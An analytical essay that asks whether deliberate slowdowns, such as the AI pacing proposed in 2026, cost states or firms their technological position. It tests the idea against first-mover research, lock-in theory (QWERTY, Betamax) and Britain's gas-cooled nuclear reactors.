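# Can deliberate slowdowns improve long-run technological position in strategic competition?

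## What is being claimed, and how can history test it?

A deliberate slowdown is a choice by a state or company to develop or deploy a technology more slowly than it could. Slowness caused by a lack of money, skill or interest does not count. States and companies in a technology race usually assume that whoever slows down falls behind, and many historical cases support this assumption. Other cases seem to contradict it, because an early leader got stuck with a worse design and a slower or later rival ended up ahead. People who want to slow a dangerous technology can cite these cases to support their position.

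AI developers and politicians are debating this question. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means holding the growth of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that if developers coordinated, they would gain the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". President Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). The journalist Elliot Leavy made the same charge in an article headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

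### Three claims

The argument that a country or company can afford to slow down may rest on any of three claims, which people often run together:

- Late entrants sometimes beat first movers.
- A leader that chooses to wait sometimes keeps its position or improves it.
- Slowing down for safety need not cost position.

A first mover here is the state or company that first develops or fields a technology. A late entrant starts after the first mover, whether by choice or not. The claims are listed from weakest to strongest, and evidence for a weaker claim does not automatically support a stronger one.

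Late entrants do sometimes win. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using books and periodicals, many of them written while the markets were still forming. In the 36 categories where they could identify the first seller, 47% of first sellers had failed and only 11% still led the market. The firms that led during a market's early growth had entered, on average, 13 years after the first seller. Disposable diapers are a typical case. Chux sold them from 1950, and Procter & Gamble, which later dominated the market, entered in 1961.

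These figures show that going first guarantees little, but they are weaker evidence that going late is better. With about ten brands in each category, pioneers with no advantage or handicap would lead in roughly one category out of ten, which is close to what Golder and Tellis found. The early leaders in their study failed only 8% of the time, but firms got into that group by succeeding, so the figure is a poor guide to how followers in general fared.

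None of this bears on a leader that waits, either. The study compares Chux with Procter & Gamble, a different company that did not lead in disposable diapers in 1950. A test of whether waiting helps would compare Chux's actual results with how it would have done had it launched five years later. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, management scholars Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik made a similar proposal in 2023, that researchers should ask how the first mover's own business would have looked had it not gone first. Comparisons with followers cannot separate the effect of timing from strengths the pioneer already had.

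Waiting for profit also differs from slowing down for safety. A company that delays a product for its own advantage chooses what to delay and for how long, and it stops waiting when waiting starts to hurt. A company that slows down for safety has to wait until the safety work is done, and it holds back whatever is most dangerous, which may also be what is most valuable. Most leaders who gained by waiting were therefore leaders who expected to gain, and a leader that slowed down for fear of an accident would probably not do as well.

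The two sides of the AI dispute also carry unequal burdens of proof. One well-documented exception refutes the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to a rival. The opposing claim, that a slowdown need not weaken a competitor's position, is easy to establish. Taken literally, it requires only one example, which could be luck, so it is not much use to a government deciding whether to slow down. That government wants to know how often a slowdown leaves a competitor's position intact, after how long a delay, and against what sort of rival.

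### Four kinds of slowdown

The word "slowdown" covers policies with quite different risks:

- Slower development: knowledge and capability themselves grow less quickly than they could.
- Withholding from use: development goes on, but the state or company does not field or release the best version it has.
- A unilateral pause: one party stops some line of work while its rivals remain free to continue.
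- A coordinated limit: several parties accept the same restriction at the same time.

Slower development and withholding are different kinds of restraint, while a unilateral pause and a coordinated limit differ in who takes part. Actual policies combine a kind of restraint with a set of participants. For example, a single company can withhold a product, and a group of states can agree to develop more slowly.

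These differences affect a state's technological position. A state that withholds a weapon it has developed can still deploy it in an emergency and has given its rivals nothing to copy, while a state that slowed its research has no such weapon in reserve.

A party that pauses alone risks falling behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI firms, describes each firm as reasoning that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a mutual slowdown to a mutual race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among AI developers that it is too risky for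 any lab to slow down alone.

A coordinated limit removes this reason for racing, provided the parties can check on each other. Fortune (2026) described an open letter on AI calling for a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Whether a limit is coordinated or unilateral depends on whose point of view one takes. If Beijing has not signed up to it, a rule that binds every American AI company is coordinated from OpenAI's point of view but unilateral from Washington's. Part of the quarrel of September 2026 comes from this. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and he promised an undiminished lead only if the pacing was coordinated. Johnson was attacking a moratorium. It is quite possible that a country would lose its lead by imposing a moratorium alone but keep it under a coordinated slowdown, in which case each man is right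 about the policy he had in mind.

### Position and lead

Strategic position means a state's or company's ability, relative to its rivals, to get what it wants over the long run through a technology, which is different from being ahead in it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to "lead in AI," on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. He complains that people who talk of a race usually treat model quality as decisive and neglect manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances. The complaint applies to older technologies too, since one country can invent a machine and get little out of it while another buys it and grows rich.

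The answer can depend entirely on when the outcome is judged. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, Golder and Tellis found that pioneers held the lead for a median of five years, though a few that led for much longer raised the average to 12. In the median category, then, an observer would have judged the pioneer the winner after three years but a follower the winner after twenty.

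Which organization counts as first depends on whether the test is building a product or selling it. In the account Golder and Tellis follow, the first working electronic computer was the ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania. Remington-Rand made the first sale, of a Univac to the Census Bureau in 1951. IBM followed in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. IBM was only two years behind the first sale, so its success is weak evidence about the value of patience.

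How much a delay matters can depend on lead time and lock-in. Lead time is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level. A leader can slow down for six months and still be ahead if its lead time is three years, but not if it is three months, unless its rival slows down too. Lock-in occurs when switching to a better design costs so much that the existing one stays in use. An early leader may get locked into a poor design, and a late entrant may find that customers or armies are already locked into the leader's.

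### Five tests for a historical case

A case bears on the claim about safety only if it can answer five questions.

1. *Did the slower side choose to be slow?* Many famous delays involved no such choice. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collects examples. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting held up the early Soviet programme for intercontinental missiles. Whatever these delays cost or gained, nobody was practising restraint.

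2. *Was safety the reason?* A state that drops a weapon because it is expensive or redundant gives up little, so it is no surprise if its position survives. The research group AI Impacts looks for something more demanding: AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up over harms that would not have fallen directly on itself. For the present question that is a little too strict, since a country that slows AI for safety also protects its own citizens. But the requirement that the actor gave up something of real value is the right one. Motives are often mixed, as with nuclear-powered aircraft, which by Maas's account fell to worries about both risk and cost.

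3. *Did the slower side gain because of the delay, or in spite of it?* Xerox began selling copiers nine years after 3M and came to lead the market. If its process would have beaten 3M's just as easily in 1950, then the nine years brought Xerox nothing and cost it nine years of sales.

4. *Did it keep the capacity to catch up quickly?* A side that slows down but keeps its engineers, factories and test sites has a short lead time to make up. One that lets them go may find that a pause of two years costs it ten.

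5. *Did anything decisive happen while it waited?* Suppose that a state lags in some weapon for a decade, catches up, and comes to no harm. If the decade was peaceful, the case shows that the lag was survivable in peacetime. A war in the fifth year might have given a different result from the same decision. In a market, the equivalent of the war is the moment when buyers settle on a standard.

The question about cause is the hardest of the five because answering it requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had the choice been different. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that nobody who makes causal claims about history can avoid counterfactuals. According to Fearon, a researcher who cannot run experiments has only two ways to test whether one event caused another. The researcher can imagine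 that the cause was absent and ask whether the effect would still have followed, or find actual cases that resemble the original but lack the cause.

Both methods are risky. With an imagined case, it is hard to have any confidence about what would have happened. With actual cases, the researcher may credit an effect to the wrong cause because the cases also differ in some other way. Having few cases makes this worse. Fearon counts degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of independent information left over for testing an explanation, as the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. One case and one variable give minus one, which allows no legitimate inference. A dozen technology races scored on all five questions would leave six, before allowing for the many other differences between battleships, medicines and software. Arguments from the history of slowdowns therefore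 rely heavily on counterfactuals, whether or not the people who make them admit it. Fearon asks them to state the counterfactual openly and defend it.

### The selection problem

The cases people cite to show that lateness pays are likely to be biased. Xerox was a late entrant in copying machines, though most people think of it as the pioneer. 3M's Thermofax was on sale from 1950, and *Business Week* counted about 30 makers of copying machines in 1959, most of them already in office copying when Xerox entered. Someone looking for successful latecomers will easily find Xerox, but not the firms that entered as late and sold almost nothing, because hardly anyone writes about them. They are also unlikely to mention Crisco, which was first in vegetable shortening in 1911 and still led the market when Golder and Tellis studied it some eighty years later. Without the latecomers that failed and the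 first movers that stayed ahead, we can't tell whether lateness helped.

Studying only successful cases can make a theory look better supported than it is. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested a popular theory that repressing organised labour helps poor countries grow. Its supporters had studied fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, all of which repressed their unions. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on the control of labour and compared the scores with growth in output per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Once she added the slow growers of the rest of the developing world, the scores accounted for 7%, and tighter control of labour went with slightly slower growth. Many stagnant countries had repressed their workers too. Geddes cautioned that so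 simple a test could not prove the theory false, but it did show that the evidence offered for the theory did not support it.

Selection is a problem even when studying a single case. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on the problem, holds that case-study researchers need to worry about selection even when they have no interest in generalising.

Omissions can also make moving first look more successful than it was. Much of the older research on first movers in business used databases of surviving firms and let the firms classify themselves. Golder and Tellis point out that 52% of businesses in one database called themselves pioneers. The databases left out pioneers that had failed, and the average market share of a pioneer came out near 30%. Including failed pioneers, Golder and Tellis put the average at 10%.

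Cases of restraint are also often missing from the record. Maas observes that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control, while a technology that nobody built gets a brief mention at most. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began, but histories of the arms race give a different impression. He concludes that people underestimate how often restraint has happened. It is less clear whether they also overestimate what states lost by it, though people probably forget a weapon most easily when giving it up had no consequences.

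The standard remedy, which Geddes recommends, is to identify every case to which a claim should apply and study all of them or a random sample. No such list of technology races exists, and it may be impossible to compile one for abandoned technologies. The next best option is to look for cases that would count against each claim: late entrants who stayed behind, leaders who waited and lost their lead, and countries that slowed an industry for safety, only for it to move abroad.

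## Why might the first to adopt a technology end up worse off, and how often does it?

A first mover can end up worse off when its early choice of design turns out badly and is expensive to reverse. Economists explain this by increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A telephone is more useful when more people own one, and engineers improve aircraft by learning from those already flying. Some technologies instead become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because builders use the best dam sites first.

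### How the worse technology can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a contest between technologies with increasing returns, and he published a revised version in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when its old equipment wears out. Each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and then keeps it. These are some of the payoffs from the 1989 version, as Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce them in *Path Dependence* (1998):

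| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 34 |

Suppose two technologies, A and B, each pay new adopters more as they gain users. The first adopter chooses A, which pays 10, over B, which pays 4. The eleventh would get 11 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has adopted B. By the fifty-first, A pays 15 and B still pays 4. Everyone chooses A, and each is right to, given what the others have done. But with more than 30 users, B would have paid each new adopter more than A does with the same number. If the payoffs rise after every tenth adopter, 100 adopters of A collect 1,450 in total, while 100 adopters of B would have collected 1,750.

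A wins this contest regardless of the order in which people arrive. Luck matters when adopters have different preferences. Suppose that half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, that they arrive in random order, and that each new user of a technology raises its payoff by 0.1 points for everyone who comes later. If B's supporters prefer it by 1 point, they will switch to A once A is more than 10 users ahead. If A's supporters prefer it by 2 points, they will switch to B only once B is more than 20 users ahead. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the gap by one in either direction. Once the gap passes either limit, every later adopter chooses the leading technology. With these figures, A wins about two-thirds of the time. Someone who knew everything except the order of arrival could calculate those odds but not predict the winner.

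Arthur compares this to an island where cars have just appeared and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them keep left, everyone else has to. Small rewards for keeping right would then change nobody's behaviour, but a large enough intervention can get everyone to switch at once. In 1967, Sweden's government switched all traffic from left to right on a single day.

Arthur's model leaves out the option of deliberate delay, because its adopters have to replace worn-out equipment. If they could wait, the payoffs in the table would give each of them a reason to let others go first, as Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). The hundredth adopter of A would get about twice what the first got. But waiting helps only if others adopt in the meantime, since the payoff from A stays at 10 if everyone waits.

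### The keyboard dispute

The theory's most famous example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rivals soon built machines without typebars. Some of these used the Ideal keyboard, whose main row had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

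QWERTY won anyway, which David attributes to touch typing, a technique that began on Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the machines that offices had, so neither would switch alone. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY.

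David argued that the industry had settled on the wrong standard, relying on the example of a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He wrote that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who retrained on it gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported rise in output at about 74%.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They consider the Navy study of the rival Dvorak keyboard "transparently rigged", and Dvorak, then a naval officer, had supervised it. Ergonomic studies have found that his keyboard has an advantage of 2% to 6%. In January 1956 the federal government announced its own trial, and a few months later it decided to keep QWERTY. A small advantage could easily be too small to justify switching. If a typist loses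 a month's output to retraining and then types 5% faster, she needs 20 months to break even.

Liebowitz and Margolis also object to the theory, pointing out that people use the term lock-in for situations that have little in common. The past may limit present choices without doing any harm, as when a whole country drives on the left. It may also leave people with something they regret, although nobody could have known better at the time. They call a lock-in remediable only if a better alternative was known, or could have been, and was worth switching to. They found no convincing case of a remediable error that a market had failed to correct.

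Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare because anyone who can correct one stands to make money. An owner of technology B in Arthur's table could offer discounts to the first adopters and recover the cost from later ones. The owner of A could do the same, but would have less to spend. With 100 adopters expected, A's owner could profitably invest up to 1,450 in attracting them and B's owner up to 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which counts 110 adopters.) Laboratory evidence supports their view. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in experiments for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). These experiments may understate how hard it is to switch, because the participants had not spent years learning to use one product, as typists have.

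Liebowitz and Margolis, however, use a definition of inefficiency that very few errors could meet. They count the cost of getting everyone to agree on a switch, so if agreement is too expensive, keeping the old technology was efficient.

Their argument is about whether markets waste wealth, not about strategic position. A country whose railways cost more to run than its rival's is at a disadvantage whether or not its engineers could have foreseen the problem. Even if every historical case of lock-in was unforeseeable or too costly to undo, followers could still have benefited from it.

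### Who gets locked in

The leader's strategic position depends on whether the rest of the world is stuck with the same design. Of 45 countries that used the Roman alphabet, Arthur counted only three (Belgium, Portugal and Turkey) with a standard alternative to QWERTY. If the keyboard slows typists down, it does so in nearly every country, and no rival of the United States gained an advantage from America's early choice.

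When customers cannot afford to switch, the leader gains even from a poor design, and a better one elsewhere is little threat. The leader has the factories, the patents and the experienced workers, and everyone else either buys from it or copies a product it already knows how to make. *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economic research, finds that competition between incompatible networks tends to lead to monopoly, after which new firms struggle to enter. That is why dominant firms often prefer their products to be incompatible with their rivals'.

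Later adopters gain when only the first adopter is locked into its early choices. Britain built its railways early and ran them with small goods wagons. American and German railways, which did not have to fit their wagons to British sidings, used larger ones. If larger wagons were cheaper to run, only Britain bore the higher costs of its early choice, and its competitors benefited from its experience.

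How far a lock-in spreads depends largely on who needs to be compatible with whom. Everyone on Arthur's island must drive on the same side of the road, but drivers on the next island can choose the other side. A coal wagon has to fit the sidings of its own network, while a telephone may have to connect with telephones abroad. The spread also depends on timing, because a country that has already built a system to the leader's design shares the leader's problem, while one that has built nothing can still choose a different design.

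A head start may also fail to lock in customers. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Before the launch, it had offered the format to two Japanese rivals, Matsushita and its subsidiary JVC, and given them technical details. Sony chose a small cassette that held one hour of tape. Matsushita had already failed with a half-hour machine and blamed the short tape. JVC's format, VHS, used a larger cassette. When the American company RCA asked for a recorder that could tape a whole football game, Matsushita had a four-hour machine working in six weeks. RCA put VHS on sale in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Sony's Beta format in the United States. By 1983, Beta had 12% of the world market.

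Liebowitz and Margolis report that *Consumer Reports* found VHS pictures better in two tests, Beta better in one and no difference in a fourth, which undercuts the common account of a better format losing by bad luck. Buyers wanted longer recordings. Sony lost partly because of the imitation effect, the gain a rival makes by copying what the leader has introduced, and partly because its rivals guessed better about what customers wanted. Waiting until 1977 to launch the same one-hour machine would have avoided neither problem.

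### Why followers can overtake

In 1915 the American economist Thorstein Veblen wrote about the penalty of taking the lead, comparing Britain with Germany, which had industrialised late. He mocked "the silly little bobtail carriages used in British goods traffic". These wagons had been good enough when Britain adopted them, but it had built its tracks, terminals and loading equipment around them, so it could not replace them without replacing much else. Germany borrowed British industrial methods without the old equipment and habits that went with them.

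Old equipment alone cannot explain such a penalty, because its owner can either keep using it or buy the same new equipment as a follower. Suppose a British mill can run its old machines for £8 a unit, while a new machine costs a German mill £9 a unit, including the price of the machine. The British mill keeps its old machines and undercuts its rival. If better machines bring the German cost down to £7, the British mill can scrap its old ones and buy the same model. A leader suffers only if something prevents it from doing what the follower does.

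Veblen's railways illustrate one such obstacle, which David calls technical interrelatedness. The parts of a system have to fit one another, so improving one part means changing the rest. This is even harder if different people own the parts and each would have to pay for changes that benefit the others.

Even Veblen's example, Britain's small coal wagons, is in doubt. Va Nee Van Vleck's 1997 research found that the wagons suited British conditions, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider her case convincing. If she is right, American and German railways used bigger wagons because their circumstances differed, and Britain was not worse off for having adopted railways first.

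The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s that followers gain because they can import methods others have already developed and tested, and can begin with the latest version. The further behind a country is, the more it can borrow and the faster it can grow. It must still find the capital and organise its industry, and Gerschenkron thought latecomers built new institutions to do this. Investment banks filled this role in Germany, and the state did in Russia.

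Catching up in this way does not take a country past the leader. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that institutions suited to catching up later become a handicap. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, after Japanese firms had spent decades refining products that others had invented. About two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into better ways of making things. Japan then fell behind in software, where start-ups mattered more than close coordination between manufacturers. Western Europe had run out of American methods to adopt by the 1970s, and it slowed down as well.

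Followers can also overtake by using an invention more widely. In Stanford HAI's interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains America's rise between 1870 and 1914 without relying on lock-in. Britain, France and Germany were scientifically stronger and made very sophisticated machine tools, but American industries adopted such tools more widely. The United States had trained far more mechanical engineers than Britain, and its engineers had closer links with industry than Germany's. On this account, Britain fell behind because of a skills shortage, which it could have had without being first. Ding's argument also suggests that a country loses less by inventing something late than by being slow to use it.

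*Leapfrogging* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1991; final version 1993) presents a model in which the follower overtakes the leader by going straight to a newer generation of a technology. In the model, workers become more productive as they gain experience, but experience with the old technology helps little with the new one.

Suppose the leader's experienced workers make 10 units an hour with the old technology and earn $10 an hour, so each unit costs $1. A poorer country pays $4 an hour, but its inexperienced workers make only 3 units an hour with the same technology, so it cannot compete at $1.33 a unit. Then a new technology arrives that lets beginners in either country make 6 units an hour. Switching would raise the leader's cost to $1.67 a unit, so it keeps the old technology. The poorer country's cost would fall to 67 cents, so it switches and takes the leader's customers. If experience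 eventually raises its output to 20 units an hour, the poorer country can pay the leader's wage of $10 and still produce at half the leader's cost.

For the lead to change hands in this way, the new technology must look worse to the leader at first, so that the leader has good reason to keep the old one. If beginners had made 15 units an hour from the start, the leader would have switched immediately and begun to gain experience as early as its rival. The follower also needs lower wages, and the new technology has to become much better with use.

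A leader cannot get these benefits by pausing. Its wages stay high, and it still has its old equipment and habits when the pause ends. A pause might stop a country from building a whole system around the first design that works, but only if the pause comes before the country has built much. Someone also has to gain the experience that leads to a better design. Germany could learn from Britain's experience because Britain had gone first.

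### How often first movers lose

In theory, going first can help or hurt. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery listed what helps a pioneer: a lead in learning and patents, early control of scarce resources such as good locations, and customers who find it costly to switch. They also listed advantages for followers, who can copy more cheaply than the pioneer could invent, wait until it is clear what buyers want, and exploit a change that catches the pioneer unprepared. Which effects are stronger varies by market.

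Golder and Tellis, who found that nearly half of pioneers failed, measured survival and market share. William Boulding and Markus Christen looked at profits instead in *First-Mover Disadvantage* (2001). They reported that pioneers tended to keep an advantage in sales but had persistently higher costs, and over the long run made less profit than later entrants.

Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) follows makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988 as they competed to store more data in the same space. Firms that trailed the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was. One possible reason, from a 1983 model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, is that a leader's better drive mostly replaces its own sales, while a follower's takes sales from other firms. Other models suggest that firms very far behind may give up. If disk drives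 are typical, a leader that slows down should expect the firms just behind it to keep going.

Lieberman and Montgomery revisited first-mover advantages in 1998 and stressed that a firm's strengths also affect when it enters a market. A company with excellent researchers may enter early, while one with factories and a sales force may wait until demand is clear. Waiting would not give the research company a sales force, so it might not benefit from entering late.

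### From firms to states

When a pioneering firm loses its market, its country may keep the lead, because the winner may come from the same country. Chux and Procter & Gamble were both American, as were 3M and Xerox, and Remington-Rand and IBM. When IBM took over the computer market, the United States kept its lead. By contrast, the American firm Ampex demonstrated the first commercially viable video recorder in 1956, but it saw little future in home use and let Sony use its patents for that market. The companies that later competed for the home market were mostly Japanese. Golder and Tellis would count both computers and video recorders as cases of a pioneer losing, but only the video recorder case is much use as evidence about national position.

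States also rarely disappear when a product fails. A government that backs a bad design usually keeps its engineers and tax revenue and can try again. But falling behind in weapons can be worse than the financial loss a company suffers, because a state may lose a war before it gets a second chance. The failure rate among firms is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a state.

Lock-in may be more common among states than among firms. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that lock-in is common because owners and entrepreneurs can profit by correcting mistakes, but they accept that bad arrangements may last much longer where nobody can do so. Defence ministries and state monopolies are often in that position. Ding warns that governments that impose technical standards early know too little about the technology and often lock in dated versions of it. However, governments can also end lock-in by ordering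 changes that no private firm could bring about, as Sweden's did when it switched traffic from the left side of the road to the right.

In the studies of firms, almost none of the successful late entrants had been leaders that chose to hold back. Most had not been in the market before, and some had tried and failed, as Matsushita had with its half-hour recorder. IBM comes closer than most to being a leader that held back, because it already dominated the older business of punched-card machines. But it had never led in electronic computers, so it gave up no lead by entering second.

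## Did early national leads in civil technology leave countries with worse designs?

Britain took an early lead in nuclear reactors, Japan in high-definition television and France in online services with its Minitel network, but most of the world later chose other designs. Accounts of each case differ on how much harm the early start did and whether the countries that came later had chosen to wait.

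### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry off heat and usually a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more uranium. Britain's first power reactors used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide gas as the coolant. American light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Water absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope that splits easily.

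Britain had little choice of reactor design at first. The United States ended nuclear cooperation in 1946 and refused to export enriched uranium, and Britain settled on a design before its own enrichment plant was running properly. Britain also wanted plutonium for bombs, and a graphite reactor can make plutonium from natural uranium. Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, produced both electricity and plutonium. Alex Chalmers, in Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*, calls it the world's first grid-scale nuclear power station. By 1965 Britain had built more nuclear stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined.

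This first generation of reactors, called Magnox after the alloy around the fuel, had to run fairly cool because the alloy lost strength above 400°C. They generated electricity about a third less efficiently than American light-water reactors. In 1964 the government announced a second generation. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom*, the state electricity generating board pushed for American technology, while the Atomic Energy Authority favoured its own advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which used enriched fuel and ran much hotter. The Authority won, and in May 1965 the Minister of Power announced an AGR station at Dungeness in Kent, calling the design "the greatest breakthrough of all time".

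The company that won the contract had put in a token bid to show that it was still in business, and the Authority had secretly helped it with the technical documents. The boilers did not fit the space for them, and the company went bust four years into the project. The station was due in 1970 but was not complete until 1983. Its cost more than doubled after adjusting for inflation, according to Kelsey (2023) in *When Missions Fail*, and no other country ever bought an AGR.

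Alec Cairncross, the head of the Government Economic Service, suspected at the time that the assessment of the bids was biased towards the AGR, but the Treasury felt it lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the assessment. In 1966 the Chancellor, James Callaghan, told his officials that disrupting the programme might damage export prospects. In 1978, when even the AGR's keenest defenders in government had given up on it, the energy secretary ordered two more AGR stations to protect the jobs of turbine and boiler makers. Britain finally bought an American-designed pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of light-water reactor, for Sizewell B, completed in 1995.

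*Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a history, describes Britain's 1965 choice of the AGR as lock-in. British engineers knew more about gas cooling than anyone else, and much of that knowledge would have been useless in a different kind of reactor. They also doubted the safety of water reactors, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made those doubts look more reasonable. But Britain had access to the alternative. Its first nuclear submarine, launched in 1960, ran on an American pressurised-water reactor, and Rolls-Royce held a licence for the design. Whether the lock-in was remediable, in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, therefore depends on whether the American design was worth switching to.

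In 1977 the economist David Henderson put the net loss from the AGR programme at up to £2.1 billion, compared with building light-water reactors instead. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* points out that at his assumed price for those reactors, Sizewell B would have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, when it actually cost £2 billion. Sizewell B is not a fair test of what Britain would have paid in 1965, because it was the only one of its kind and the generating board added an extra containment dome and two more backup systems. Still, Henderson compared the AGR's actual costs with hoped-for costs for light-water reactors, so the true loss was probably smaller than his upper figure.

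Chalmers instead blames the decline of British nuclear power on poor management, public inquiries, neglect of nuclear waste and a regulator with no reason to approve anything. The last two AGR stations took eight years to build, and one of them came within 5% of its original cost estimate. Between 1990 and 1996, new managers raised the share of time the English AGRs were operating from 47% to 76%. But Kay writes in *Britain's 'great leap forward' was start of nuclear power failure* that the economics were hopeless even with the capital costs written down to almost nothing, and the company running the stations collapsed in 2002. Cheap gas-fired power would have hurt water reactors too, though, so the collapse is weak evidence about which reactor Britain should have chosen.

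### Why light water won

The American design was first developed for submarines. Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy ran two reactor projects in parallel, one cooled by water and the other by liquid sodium. The sodium reactor leaked, and the water-cooled one took the submarine *Nautilus* to sea in January 1955. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) describes how the government then turned a cancelled aircraft-carrier reactor into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. It opened in 1957 and cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. But the Yankee reactor, built by New England utilities, cost 23% less than projected and reached full power in 1961.

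Manufacturers then sold 14 plants on turnkey contracts, under which the supplier delivers a finished plant at an agreed price, and lost heavily on them. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) found that the low prices led utilities to underestimate what nuclear plants cost, and many later ordered plants without a guaranteed price. Utilities had already ordered most of today's plants by the time actual costs for the earliest commercial plants were available.

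Robin Cowan's 1990 paper, *Nuclear Power Reactors*, made this history a leading example of lock-in. Cowan argued that light water came to dominate the market although people considered it inferior to other technologies. The navy adopted it early and spent heavily on its development, and by the time other designs were ready, it was too well established to dislodge. This is Arthur's model with the navy as the first adopter. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, agrees that light water was not an obvious choice, and notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed set to dominate in the first years of civil nuclear power. The American utilities' experience also supports Cowan on one point, because buyers who had no reliable cost figures could not have picked the winner on cost.

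Light-water reactors were not clearly the wrong choice. They waste neutrons and run at lower temperatures than gas-cooled reactors, but they are compact, and the pressurised type combines cooling and moderation in a single sealed circuit. When the British generating board argued for switching to pressurised-water reactors, it said they had substantially lower capital costs than advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs). But by then the world had about 150 pressurised-water reactors and only five AGR stations, so the comparison reflected experience as well as design. We don't know how far AGR costs would have fallen if as many had been built.

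Britain's early lead also poses a difficulty for Cowan's argument. Britain built 26 Magnox reactors and led the world in civil nuclear power for about a decade, so if early adoption determined which design won, gas cooling should have had a good chance. The navy's spending may explain why gas cooling still lost, but in that case the size of the investment mattered more than its date. Countries could also change course. France too began with gas-cooled graphite reactors, but it switched to the American type around 1970 and built a standard version in large numbers.

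This case shows both kinds of lock-in. Britain was almost the only country to stay with the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), and it bore the cost alone. Much of the rest of the world settled on light-water reactors, and American companies held the designs. By the 1960s, Westinghouse was exporting pressurised-water reactors to Belgium and France.

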